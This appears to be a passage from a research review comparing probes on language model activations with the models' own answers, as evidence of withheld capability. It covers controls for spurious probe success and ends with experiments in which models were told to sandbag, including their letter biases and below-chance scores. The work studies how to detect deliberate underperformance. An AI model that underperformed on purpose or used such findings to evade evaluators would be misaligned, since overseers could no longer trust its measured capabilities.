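Factual recall gives better evidence for a gap that thresholds don't explain. Gekhman and colleagues, who define hidden knowledge by how often a score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions were about who somebody was married to, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, and who wrote a book, all of which are hard to guess and have one clear answer. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 replies, and another language model marked them against the reference answer. They added the reference answer to the candidates for the 64%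 of questions where the model had not produced it.

The probe ranked answers better than any score based on output probabilities in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output score was always P(True), the probability the model gives to a positive verdict when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Llama's gap was small because its P(True) ranked answers well. If the probe had been compared only with Llama's probability of writing each answer, Llama would have appeared to have much more hidden knowledge.

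For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also never gave the correct answer in other words and assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%. A probe that only tracked how likely the model was to write an answer could not have done this, because these answers were all unlikely.

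These percentages can easily make the model's possible improvement look larger than it is. Its ordinary most-likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled candidates raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always included among the candidates, the probe picked a correct one 32.0% of the time, but only an evaluator who already knew the answer could have included it.

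#### Could calibration explain it?

A single misplaced threshold explained most of the gap in the logic experiment, but it cannot explain these results, because the measure depends only on how a score ranks the answers to each question. A bias that differs from answer to answer could still contribute. A model tends to assign lower probability to longer answers and higher probability to common names, whether or not they are correct. For the Volvo B58 bus, the model strongly favoured writing "BMW". Asking the model to judge each answer should remove part of this bias, but models can be biased in their judgements too. The correct "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" both had a P(True) score of 0.980, and the measure counts a tie as a failure.

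Gekhman and colleagues also gave the probe an advantage unrelated to activations by training it on 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the three output scores had no training. A fairer comparison would use a small classifier that combined the output scores and learned from the same questions. It could correct for answer length, for instance, or learn when P(True) is reliable. Nobody knows how much of the 40% such a classifier would recover. The answers that the models never wrote suggest that it would not recover everything, though they are stronger evidence of knowledge missing from the models' writing than of knowledge missing from their verdicts.

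Recent work suggests that difficulty recalling facts is common, even in much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and used only their behaviour to distinguish the facts they had stored from those they could recall. Storage was nearly saturated in frontier models, but recall could still improve considerably. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly, and helped most with obscure facts and questions asked in the reverse direction. It is therefore normal for these models to fail a factual question and then answer it correctly after reasoning.

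### Disagreement without deceit

The debate over whether such gaps amount to lying began before most of these experiments. Liu and colleagues gave the example of a model that assigns high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favours "no". They noted that such a disagreement could mean different things depending on how confident the output and the probe each were, and proposed three categories.

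The researchers used "confabulation" for cases where the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. The probe is right more often in these cases only because its confidence is more realistic. "Deception" covers cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They took the word from earlier papers, kept it in quotation marks, and said that such a disagreement is necessary for deception but not enough to establish it. Heterogeneity means that the model and the probe do well on different questions, so the probe can be more accurate on average without being more reliable on every question.

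One study compared probes with the models' own answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small and old by present standards. It used general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). On BoolQ, the probes were about one point more accurate than the answers. On SciQ, they were 2.7 points more accurate for GPT2-XL and 4.5 for GPT-J. Averaging the predictions from the probe and the model's output was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six pairings of model and dataset, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. Averaging would not have helped if the output had only been a degraded copy of what the probe could read.

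CREAK was the exception, with a lead of 12.4 points for GPT2-XL and 20.6 for GPT-J, and it was the only set with many cases in the "deception" category. But the models' own answers there were only 51.1% and 50.4% accurate, close to what they would have scored by always giving the same answer. The logic experiment gives reason to suspect a misplaced threshold. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each set and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially.

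Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs gave it access to labelled examples, which the probe already had. The fine-tuned model's own answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 on BoolQ. On SciQ and CREAK, then, fine-tuning improved the model's answers by more than the probe's lead over the original model's answers.

### The value of labelled examples

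*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of this advantage. In the experiment, models sorted requests into eight classes based on whether each request needed outside information, whether it needed processing such as arithmetic, and whether carrying it out would change something in the world. A request to set an alarm, for example, changes something but needs no outside information. Linear probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 requests. When the same models stated the labels themselves after seeing four examples, they got all three right for 54–69%.

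The researchers trained the probes and a set of surface baselines on the same 1,600 labelled requests. Surface baselines are predictors that see only the visible text. They scored 83–86%, so even counting words worked much better than asking the language model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model's stated labels were right 68.0% of the time, the best surface baseline 86.0% and the probe 94.0%. A predictor without access to the model can therefore account for about 18 of the 26 percentage points between the model's stated labels and its probe.

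The activations still added something. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the Llama probe got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, compared with at most 38.6% for the surface baselines. But much of the original gap probably reflects the labelling scheme. For example, it counts "find a hotel" as a request for information, even if the person obviously means to book a room. A probe can learn such conventions from hundreds of cases, while the model had a written description and four examples. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods had different access and that other prompts or training might close the gap.

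### Where honest models show large gaps

The gap is large on questions about common misconceptions, even when the comparison uses output probabilities instead of text. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, to separate right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA. The probes had AUCs of 0.80–0.97. The researchers also tested P(True) and measures of output uncertainty on four of the models, and none had an AUC above 0.64.

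They then repeated the comparison for Qwen2-7B on other kinds of questions. They replaced the ordinary probe with a simpler one, which averages the activations for right answers and for wrong answers, then checks which average a new answer's activations are closer to.

| Questions | AUC of P(True) | AUC from activations |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
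| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The activations had a large advantage on questions about misconceptions and almost none elsewhere. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the same paper reports an AUC of 0.64 for P(True) with this model on TruthfulQA in another comparison, but even that figure leaves a gap of 0.30. Cho and colleagues explain that TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite confident wrong answers. The model has learned the misconceptions that people repeat, and its output probabilities reflect its confidence in them.

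It is harder to say whether the model also represents the truth in these cases. When the researchers pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction while it was writing, its error rate fell from 56% to 52%, and pushing the opposite way raised it to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect, so the probe's direction has some influence on what the model says. But probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three sets, depending on the model, and did worse than chance on a fifth set, HaluEval. A probe that had found a general record of what the model takes to be true should transfer better. These probes may partly have learned to recognize popular misconceptions. Training on several sets together raised the average AUC on an unseen set to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models.

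Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found a similar division by subject. They trained probes to pick the correct option and subtracted the accuracy of the model's own answers from the probes' accuracy. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
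| Science and mathematics exams (MMLU) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Social science exams (MMLU) | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Humanities exams (MMLU) | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Algorithmic puzzles (BBH) | +4.4 | +5.5 |
| Language puzzles (BBH) | +5.1 | +3.9 |
| Stereotypes about religion (BBQ) | +0.7 | +10.6 |
| Stereotypes about age (BBQ) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
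| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +21.3 | +19.6 |

The stereotype questions describe a situation and ask, for example, which of two people did something. In about half of them the description doesn't say, so the right choice is "undetermined". Llama chose that option 13–27% of the time, while its probes chose it 38–51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that the model is biased towards definite answers even when it should abstain. This sounds like another form of the bias towards YES. They compared the probe with the model's uncorrected answers, so some of the 29 points might disappear if one added a constant to the score of the "undetermined" option.

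For the mathematics problems and puzzles, they suggest that models trained to write out their reasoning do not fully use their internal representations when they must answer immediately. If so, the gap on these tasks comes partly from the test format.

### When the probe answers a different question

A striking gap can also appear because the probe and the output measure different things. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps, with an earlier step already answered, and had them continue from there. In some versions, the supplied answer was too large by one or by a factor of ten, or had the wrong unit.

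Linear probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five setups, which used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The result held on new problems and on a type of error left out of training. The best of six measures of uncertainty in the output had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.69. Four of the setups used ordinary instruction-tuned models, and none of these models hedged in any of their 258 answers each.

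The probe could not predict whether the mistake would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged 32–39% of cases instead of 96–100%, but the final answers did not become more accurate. The probe's signal therefore seems to have had little to do with why the models failed, and it doesn't establish that they noticed the mistake and kept quiet about it. The four ordinary models were right only 23–31% of the time even on clean problems.

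The output measures captured general uncertainty about the next word, and none of them tested whether an earlier step was wrong. So the difference between 0.98 and 0.69 isn't a readout gap in the sense used here, because the two figures don't come from the same question about the correct answer.

### What to expect without concealment

Almost any gap is possible between a probe and the model's text. In the YES-or-NO experiment, the probe's accuracy was 89.8%, about 40 points above the model's.

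Fitting a threshold to the margin makes the expected gap much smaller. For a model that does the task well, the logic results suggest that the probe will lead by about 0.01 in AUC, or two points of accuracy. For a small model that has only partly learned the task, a lead of 0.08 to 0.12 would not be unusual. These figures come from tasks with a fixed set of answers. There is no comparable estimate for free writing, partly because features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probe does.

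The gap between probes and answers depends on the subject of the test at least as much as on the size of the model. Tests of dangerous knowledge in biology or chemistry resemble science exams more than they resemble TruthfulQA, and on science exams the probes of Park and colleagues had no meaningful lead even over uncorrected answers. A lead of 10 or 20 points on such a test would be well outside what they found in honest models, though it would be typical on questions about misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA. The comparison with frontier models is weak, however, because the probing studies tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

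Small leads can also arise by chance. On the MMLU science questions, Qwen's answers and its probe were almost equally accurate but disagreed on about one question in ten. At that rate, a test of 200 questions would produce about 20 disagreements. If each were equally likely to favour the answers or the probe, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of √20/200, or 2.2 percentage points, so a four-point lead for the probe would not be surprising.

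An evaluator can probably best judge what gap is normal for a particular model by measuring its gap on harmless questions of similar difficulty, with the same format and answer labels. A bias towards YES, a habit of leaving out the answer or confusion about the answer letters should show up on both sets of questions. If the gap appears only on dangerous subjects, these explanations become much less likely, but the model may have been trained to avoid those subjects rather than be sandbagging.

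## When the probe creates the gap

An answer probe is trained separately from the model, on its own set of examples. It can use anything in the model's activations that correlates with the correct answer, whether or not the model uses that information to answer. A probe can therefore be more accurate than the model's own answers even when the model is withholding nothing. This can happen for several reasons, which require different controls to detect.

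| How the probe gains its advantage | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|
| It learns the task, or memorises answers, from its own labels | Held-out structures or topics; training on random labels; an untrained or weaker model |
| It picks up the wording or length of the answer | A surface baseline; questions whose wording gives nothing away |
| Its labels contain mistakes that follow the wording | Exact labels, or marking by independent judges |
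| The researcher reports the best of many layers | Choosing the layer on the training data alone |
| It saw many examples and the model saw none | A calibrated margin, or a larger predictor fitted to the model's output on the same examples |

### Learning the task from labels

A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they contain a lot of information about the prompt's words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A high score might then reflect what the probe learned and be weak evidence about the model.

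Their remedy is the control task. The real task in their main experiment was to give each word in a sentence its part of speech, from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English predicts these tags. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

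selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe was so good at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

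An evaluator can build a similar control for an answer probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test asks which company made various products, the same 50 companies recur as candidate answers, and the probe judges 85% of the candidates correctly. The evaluator then randomly assigns each company a fixed label, "right" or "wrong", for all questions and trains a second probe on these labels. If the second probe scores 80%, the selectivity is 5 points, and the first probe could have done well just by learning which companies are usually the right answer. If it scores 55%, memorised names can't explain much of the first probe's accuracy. The control works only if items such as these companies appear in both training and test. Testing on companies that never appeared in training is a more direct way to stop the probe from relying on memorised names, and Villuri and colleagues did the equivalent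 when they held out whole logical structures.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

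Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a method that probes a model through its prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, so it looked like the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

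### Answers that look right

Correct answers often differ from wrong ones in style. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six features of an answer's wording, including its length, its negations and how much it hedged, to try to separate the two in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The features reached an AUC of 0.715 with no information about what the answers meant. The negation count helped most, presumably because the correct response to a misconception is often a denial. Leaving it out lowered the AUC to 0.641.

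The largest gaps in honest models also appeared on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues found that P(True), a model's own verdict on an answer, never exceeded an AUC of 0.64 there. A probe that did little more than count negations might have beaten that score and appeared to reveal hidden knowledge. Their probes scored 0.80–0.97, so wording probably explains only part of the gap, but an evaluator should compare probes with the 0.715 baseline as well as with P(True).

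Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this advice into a formula. The floor is the score that simple features of the text can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, which Garg sets to 1 when nobody can estimate it. The probe then gets credit for

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to well-known probes for whether a statement is true. On two datasets of statements comparing numbers, a classifier given only short sequences of letters and words was 97–99% accurate, so a probe's success there is almost no evidence about the model. But when Garg trained that classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%. The published probes scored 97% on the same transfer, which gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. The transfer result is much better evidence that the probes found something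 in the model, because wording learned from one dataset was useless on the other.

In other recent studies, activation probes beat text-based classifiers by smaller margins. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies came within 0.01–0.03 AUC of activation probes at detecting sycophantic replies by Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03–0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B.

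A probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly can also gain an advantage from the question itself. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that such a probe can succeed by recognising difficult kinds of question, without any information about what the model knows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with three categories of question, which the models answered correctly 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of the time. The probe scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the strongest prompt-based predictor overall and 2.5 points lower on the obscure questions, but both differences were within the noise.

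### When the model writes the answer

Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of logical arguments before they settled on YES-or-NO questions. Writing conclusions is closer to how most earlier probing studies worked. Probes on the activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. The team then fitted a classifier to ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness.

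| Labels | AUC of the ten features | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Independent judges, strict marking (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Independent judges, lenient marking (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The features matched the probe under the first kind of label and beat it by about 13 points under the other two. Combining the features with the activations did not help. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the error was often visible in the text. Even before the model began its answer, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success better than any probe. The activations may still have contained knowledge that the text lacked, but this experiment could not show it.

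The labels caused a separate problem. Keyword matching marks an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer. Longer answers have more chances to match, so the label partly reflects length, and a probe that tracked length would seem to detect correctness. Testing on new arguments would not expose this, because length would affect those labels too. In the experiment, the false signal did survive transfer to new material. When two frontier models judged the answers instead, agreeing on 99–100% of them, the share marked strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that passed keyword matching were wrong.

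Random marking errors would mostly make a probe look worse, but errors that correlate with some feature of the text can create a gap.

### How much depends on the premises

In the YES-or-NO version, the labels were exact and every answer had the same form, but the probe on Qwen3-0.6B could still use how plausible a conclusion sounded. Deleting the premises lowered its AUC only from 0.962 to 0.817. Because the model might process an unusual prompt with no premises differently, Villuri and colleagues also replaced the premises with those of another argument. The AUC was nearly the same, at 0.828.

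The probe's AUC exceeded chance by 0.462 with the right premises and by 0.317 or 0.328 without them. Roughly 70% of its apparent success could therefore come from the conclusion alone, and the remaining 0.13–0.15 or so depended on the premises. These proportions varied greatly with the type of false conclusion. When false conclusions were made by negating true ones, a probe without the premises reached an AUC of 0.933.

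A plausible conclusion can raise the model's YES–NO margin as well as the probe's score, so these controls do not reduce the gap between the two by 70%. At 0.887, the margin outscored both of the probes that lacked the right premises, which suggests that it also reflects the logic. To separate the effects of plausible wording and logic on the probe's remaining lead of 0.076, an evaluator would have to measure the margin under the same two controls. In the maze task, the proposed coordinates gave no hint of the answer, so plausible wording can't have produced the probe's 0.118 lead over the margin on short routes.

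### Labels that follow the model's opinion

Even with perfectly accurate labels, it can be unclear whether a probe detects correctness or the model's own judgement of its answer, because a model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions on mathematics and films, then say whether they believed each answer was correct. Lu compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that detects correctness should give the rejected right answers higher scores.

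Lu fitted probes to correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, the probes ranked wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected in most pairs (57–87%). Lu concludes that a probe's success on a new subject does not by itself show that the probe detects correctness.

A probe for what the model believes might suit an evaluator looking for withheld answers, but P(True) is an essential comparison for such a probe. In these experiments the models gave their judgments when asked, so P(True) would have revealed them without access to activations. How often such conflicts arise in ordinary use is unknown, because Lu selected questions on which a model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently.

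### Picking the best layer

A researcher can train a separate probe on every layer and report the highest score, but there is only one output margin. Suppose that probes on 30 layers all have a true AUC of 0.70, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 scores would average about 0.74. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller.

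The remedy is to choose the layer before looking at the test questions. Villuri and colleagues did this, and layer 18 scored best in all 30 rounds. The precaution changed their result by at most 0.001, so layer selection did not create their gap. Lu averaged over a fixed range of layers, from 40% to 80% of the way through each network.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be the one where it can memorise most easily. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

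### Training both sides

Researchers often compare a probe trained on hundreds of examples with a model that has only an instruction. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was tested on identifying rhetorical parallelism and scored 0.93 when probed and 0.18 when prompted, on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. Part of that gap reflects how poorly a very small model follows an unfamiliar instruction, since GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 from a prompt alone.

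Adding the probe's training examples to the prompt may not make the comparison fair. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that this did not improve the model's performance as a classifier, and that in content moderation more examples tended to make it worse. A better method is to fit a second classifier to the model's output scores, using the same labels and the same training and test questions as the probe. The simplest such classifier is the calibrated margin, which fits a single number. Because that number doesn't change the AUC, comparing AUCs requires a classifier that combines several output scores.

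Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show how much this can matter in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote physics problems containing an irrelevant detail, such as the area of the laboratory floor in a question about kinetic energy. They then tried to predict which problems would make Qwen2.5-7B less confident in the right answer when that detail changed. A probe had an AUC of 0.760, far above the 0.480 of an AI judge that was not trained for the task. But a classifier trained on the same labels, using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (how spread out they are), reached 0.727.

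Mishra and colleagues compared the last two predictors by repeatedly resampling the problems and calculating the difference in their scores on each sample. They found no reliable advantage for the probe, but with only 135 groups of problems, they could easily have missed a small one. Their probe also predicted unstable confidence rather than correct answers, so the study is more useful as an example of how to compare readouts than as an estimate of the usual gap.

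### Decodable information that the model does not use

A probe can pass all these controls and still find information that has no effect on the model's answer. What one layer adds to the activations can remain there even if later layers don't respond to it. The probe can use any direction in the activation vector, including directions that the weights of later layers don't pick out.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers took trials where a model had chosen the wrong one of about 50 candidates, and trained a probe on the model's final-layer activations to find the right one. In one setting the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. The correct value was present in the activations but did not determine the output, and nobody had given the model a reason to withhold it.

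In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a truth probe relies on overlap with those that affect the model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe's weights aligned with each one, and again by how strongly the model's True–False margin responded to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

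Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to make the rankings, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-specific ones changed 8.5%. The changes did not make the answers more accurate. In one set of 90 changed answers, 86 went from True to False, so even the features that affected the output did not simply switch the model between a false answer and a true one it was withholding.

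This mismatch varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods could decode a concept's category in all four models, but the directions they found only weakly influenced the words that Qwen3 14B predicted.

For a claim about concealed capability, whether the model can use the information a probe finds matters as much as the probe's accuracy. Information that never affects the output is not a capability in the sense used by Greenblatt and colleagues, because no reasonable prompt would bring it out. To find out whether the model can use the information, researchers have to change the activations or the prompt and see whether the model's answers improve.

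### When the controls are too strict

When a surface baseline matches a probe, the model may still have the knowledge, because the text and the activations may both contain the answer. In Garg's study, probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status were 94–98% accurate, while a classifier that saw only the conversation was 92–98% accurate. The conversations came from language models playing users and revealed those attributes by design, so the result could not show whether the tested model represented them.

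Comparing a model with another can hide knowledge in a different way. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. But pairs of models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that had learned when one model would succeed could often predict the other's success. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

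An untrained network, or one too weak to do the task, is a better control than an equally capable model. If a probe succeeds on such a network, it must be getting the answer from the text or from its own training. Finding the answer in an equally capable model is no evidence that the tested model lacks it. Even with a better control, accuracy alone can miss a difference. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on a network with untrained upper layers and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 and 31.4 respectively, which suggests that it relied more on memorised words in the untrained network.

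Better questions avoid much of this conflict. If the surface baseline scores at chance, as it did for the maze coordinates, subtracting it removes none of the probe's real signal. Deliberately misleading wording also helped in Choo and colleagues' request-sorting test, where it widened the Llama probe's lead over the best text classifier from about 8 points to 22.

### When the probe is too simple

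A linear probe can also make the opposite mistake and miss information that the model has. The best-known case is a small network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. Garg calculated that someone who knew which player had placed each disc, but ignored later colour changes, could describe the board with 80% accuracy. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached only 74%, which would suggest that the network did not track the changes. A nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the available headroom. When researchers instead labelled the discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, a linear probe reached 99%. The network had encoded the information linearly, but the first set of labels did not match that encoding.

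Knowledge of an answer might be hard to find for the same reasons. Liu and colleagues inferred that the models they studied must encode some of it nonlinearly, because combining the models' output with a linear probe worked better than the probe alone. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in object-counting image models that changed the model's answer when replaced, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

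A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. An evaluator can try a small nonlinear probe, but that probe will also be better at learning the task by itself. If it succeeds, the evaluator should check that the same kind of probe fails on random labels and on a model known to be too weak for the task.

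## Answer patterns and logits of models made to underperform

Honest models can give wrong answers because of a misplaced threshold or a swapped pair of letters. To test whether deliberate underperformance looks different, researchers have instructed or trained models to do badly, then examined which wrong answers the models gave and how much probability they still assigned to the right ones.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

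Clinical psychologists have long tested for malingering (faking an impairment) with symptom validity tests, in which the examinee must choose between a right and a wrong answer on every item. Someone who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time, so someone who is right far less often must be recognising the correct answer and avoiding it. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls scores below chance the best determinant of malingering.

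Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" to single-digit sums. Tsuji laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row, and a guesser would get ten wrong in a row with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An occasional right answer doesn't spoil the test. Another suspect got 5 out of 22 right, and the probability of a guesser getting five or fewer is

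[C(22,0) + C(22,1) + … + C(22,5)] / 2²² = 35,443 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.8%.

In laboratory studies, forced-choice tests detect 40–60% of people who are faking and correctly clear about 95% of genuine cases (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019, *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*). Nearly half of the fakers work out how the test detects faking and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. In a study of 1,032 forensic examinees, giving several tests was more likely than giving one to produce a below-chance score (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009, *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*).

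Language models usually face more than two options, which makes below-chance scores harder to establish. With ten options, a guesser gets ten questions wrong in a row 35% of the time, and it takes 66 wrong answers in a row to bring the probability below 0.1%. A below-chance score is also weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model choosing among ten options only has to find one that is clearly wrong, whereas with two it can't reliably avoid the right answer without identifying it. The score therefore proves that the model has some information about the answer, but not that it could have picked it.

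A low score can also be accidental. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* gives systematic technical or procedural errors as another cause of below-chance results in hearing tests. Similarly, the honest Qwen model ranked almost every question backwards, apparently because it had swapped the meanings of two answer letters.

### Small models that fell back on a letter

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) applied the clinical test to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 ten-option exam questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker. The analysis, registered in advance, required at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject to fall significantly below the 10% chance rate, which at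 this sample size meant scoring roughly 6% or less.

None did; the lowest score under this instruction was 15.6%. The table gives accuracy in two of the subjects, including under a further instruction to pick the option least likely to be correct.

| Model and subject | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, economics | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
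| Phi 3.5 mini, economics | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, economics | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, law | 30.0% | 30.6% | 12.0% |
| Phi 3.5 mini, law | 27.4% | 23.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, law | 26.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% |

Telling Qwen and Phi to underperform usually didn't change their answers, which stayed the same on 61–89% of questions. But when asked for the least likely option, they avoided the right answer even on many questions they got wrong when answering honestly. In economics, Qwen picked the right answer 54.6% of the time when answering honestly and 2.4% of the time when asked for the least likely option. One would expect this if ruling out an answer takes less knowledge than choosing it.

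When told to underperform, Llama changed its behaviour mainly by favouring certain answer letters. It answered E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1% of the time, whereas its honest answers were spread almost evenly across the letters. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction to underperform raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

In the first study, the options always appeared in the same order, so Llama might have favoured E and F because of something about the options that tended to appear there. In the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli rotated the options of all 2,000 questions by a random number of places. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. The share of E was higher than in the first study, though the model and questions were the same. The registered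 test required Llama to repeat the same letter on more than half of the questions. Llama did so on 37.3%, and Cacioli reported the outcome as ambiguous.

Some knowledge of the right answer still affected Llama's choices, though a strong preference for E hid most of the effect. After the rotation, Llama was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% of the time when it was at A. Its overall accuracy when answering honestly was 38.0%. A model that ignored the questions would choose E equally often whether or not E was correct. Since E was correct for about a tenth of the questions, these figures imply that Llama chose E about 47% of the time when E was wrong.

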